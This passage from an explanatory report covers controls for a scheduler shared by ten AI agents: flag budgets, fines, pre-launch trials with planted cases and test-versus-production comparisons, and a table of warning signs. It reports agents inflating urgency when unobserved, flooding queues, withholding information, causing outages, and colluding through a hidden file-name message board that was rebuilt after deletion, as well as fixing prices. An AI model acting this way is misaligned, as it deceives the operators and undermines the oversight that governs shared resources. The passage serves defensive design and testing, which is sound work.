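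The approver and auditors together have about 30 checks a week, which take two and a half hours at five minutes each. Approving code changes takes much longer, so automated tests approve changes that are easy to undo. If 150 changes a week still need a person and each takes ten minutes, that adds 25 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping the approver's load within a set limit. To do this, the scheduler could pause routine work whenever an approval has waited more than half an hour.

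If the agents save their flags for urgent jobs and can't manufacture marks, the early slots are worth about 23.0 units an hour, compared with 20.9 with visible marks alone and 23.7 if every agent is honest.

### When the agents belong to ten companies

If each agent instead belongs to a different company and an independent firm runs the cluster, nobody can rewrite all ten agents' instructions, and a company that restrains its agent loses slots to the others. In simulations cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, language models sharing a fishery or a pasture usually used it up quickly, though they could have sustained it. The framework therefore recommends enforcing limits through the shared infrastructure instead of relying on restraint.

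| Part of the design | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' aims | The company judges them on the total | Each company sets its own, and the scheduler enforces limits |
| Evidence of an outage | The company's monitoring | Monitoring by the cluster's operator |
| Flags | Four for each agent | Four for each verified company, with extra ones for sale |
| Penalty | Loss of flags | A payment from the company's deposit |
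| Approver | One employee | Each company approves its own code, and a neutral reviewer handles queue claims |
| Appeals against a penalty | A manager decides | A named arbitrator decides by a fixed deadline |
| Records | The company's own log | A shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed |

A company's own monitoring is no longer independent evidence, because the company gains if the monitoring shows an outage. The shared rules can require companies to sign their records, but a signature proves only that a company stands by a record, which may still be false. If evidence is confidential, a trusted third party could check it and confirm, for example, that a contract has a deadline today without revealing the contract.

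The companies also have to agree on what the terms and dates in a request mean. One system may read 03-07-2026 as 7 March and another as 3 July. A "deadline" might be the time when a customer needs the result, or an internal target that nobody outside the company would notice being missed. The rules should define "deadline" and set a date format before the operator fines anyone.

With an audit rate of one tenth and a detection rate of one half, as in the earlier audit example, the fine has to exceed about 30 units, or about 13 times the average value to each company of an hour's early service. The operator should collect a deposit at least as large as the fine before a company's agent joins, because the company might otherwise leave without paying.

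Extra flags help a company that really has more emergencies. Unlike in the pricing example, the operator doesn't know what each job is worth, so it would have to guess a price and raise it if audits showed that companies were buying flags for routine work.

The companies should be able to read the priority rules so that they can plan around them and challenge them. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the exact conditions that trigger emergency limits, so that agents can't stay just below them. The operator should also keep secret which jobs it will audit.

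### A trial before launch

The company with ten agents can start its trial without running any jobs. Copies of the agents read the same 300 recorded jobs and decide which ones to flag. Some copies' flags affect service, while other copies' flags go into a private log. In each case, half of the copies see an empty queue and half see a full one, which makes 1,200 answers. Every copy has the same number of flags left and also estimates the loss if each job waits one hour.

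If copies of the agent flag more jobs when flags affect service, the company should investigate before launch, because the estimated loss from a one-hour wait should not depend on the queue or on who reads the estimate. If paired answers differ on a tenth of the jobs, 300 pairs are enough to measure the overall change in flagging to within about 3.6 percentage points.

The trial also needs planted cases that a person has confirmed are urgent. At the rates in this example, only 15 of the 300 jobs would be urgent without a visible mark. Even if the agents recognised all 15, they might miss up to 18% of such jobs in use. With 60 planted cases and no misses, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The company should set its pass marks in advance. For example, it might postpone the launch if flagging rises by more than five points when flags affect service, or if the agents miss more than three of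 the 60 planted cases.

The ten agents then have to run together for a simulated week, because agents that behave well alone may not in a group. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. They used file names as a hidden message board, and one agent justified continuing partly because its peers were doing the same, neither of which a test of a single agent would have revealed.

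During the simulated week, the company can delay replies, make a sub-agent unavailable and stage an outage. It can also let one agent restart a service, to see whether failures start happening before that agent's jobs. The company should tell the agents in some runs that they are in a test and in others that they are in production. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this comparison as a way to detect collusion, and it could also expose agents that inflate urgency only when they think nobody is watching.

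The company also needs to test the approver. It can mix known false claims into the normal workload and count how many the approver catches, then give the same claims to someone with plenty of time. If the second person catches many more, the approver probably has too much to do. After launch, the company can apply the new rules to a random half of the jobs first, as Google did on its network.

### Warning signs after launch

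Some of the most harmful behaviour doesn't change urgency labels, so the company should also track how many requests each finished job takes and what agents knew while they waited.

| Sign in the records | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rises, and audits find mostly routine jobs | Inflation or a vague definition | Repeat the private-log test, then clarify the definition or suspend flags |
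| Short outages often precede one agent's jobs | The agent causes them | Remove its power to restart the service |
| Requests per finished job rise, but labels don't change | Flooding | Cap requests per account and retry centrally |
| Deadlines move, but agents never withdraw a flag | Withheld information | Make flags expire and refund those that agents withdraw |
| Two agents repeatedly give way to each other | An alliance | Search shared files and hide individual flags |
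| Approvals get faster as the queue grows | An overloaded approver | Plant more false claims, pause routine work and call the deputy |
| Agents have flags left, but urgent jobs wait | Penalties that are too harsh | Review recent verdicts and reduce the penalty |
| Many agents change their behaviour in the same hour | A real outage or a fault in a shared model | Let the approver set the order while someone investigates |
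| Slots stay busy after an agent stops | Sub-agents that are still running | Stop sub-agents with their parent and set a time limit |

If wait times grow, the company should check request counts before it tightens the definition of "urgent", because agents may be flooding the queue with requests, as in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

Withheld information is harder to find, because a log records what an agent read but not always what it should have passed on. Refunding an agent for a withdrawn flag gives it a reason to report that a deadline has moved. The scheduler can also ask the agent, just before a job starts, whether anything has changed since it submitted the job. An auditor can then compare the answer with the messages the agent had received.

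Blocking direct messages doesn't reliably prevent alliances. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they had all bought at the same price. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Deleting a hidden channel may not be enough either. OpenAI cleared its agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way.

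Most of these signs can have an innocent cause, so the company should start with a response that is easy to reverse. In the example, suspending flags for ten hours and relying on visible marks loses about 21 units, slightly less than the early slots produce in one hour. The loss falls mainly on urgent jobs without a visible mark, so the company should keep appeals open while the flags are off.
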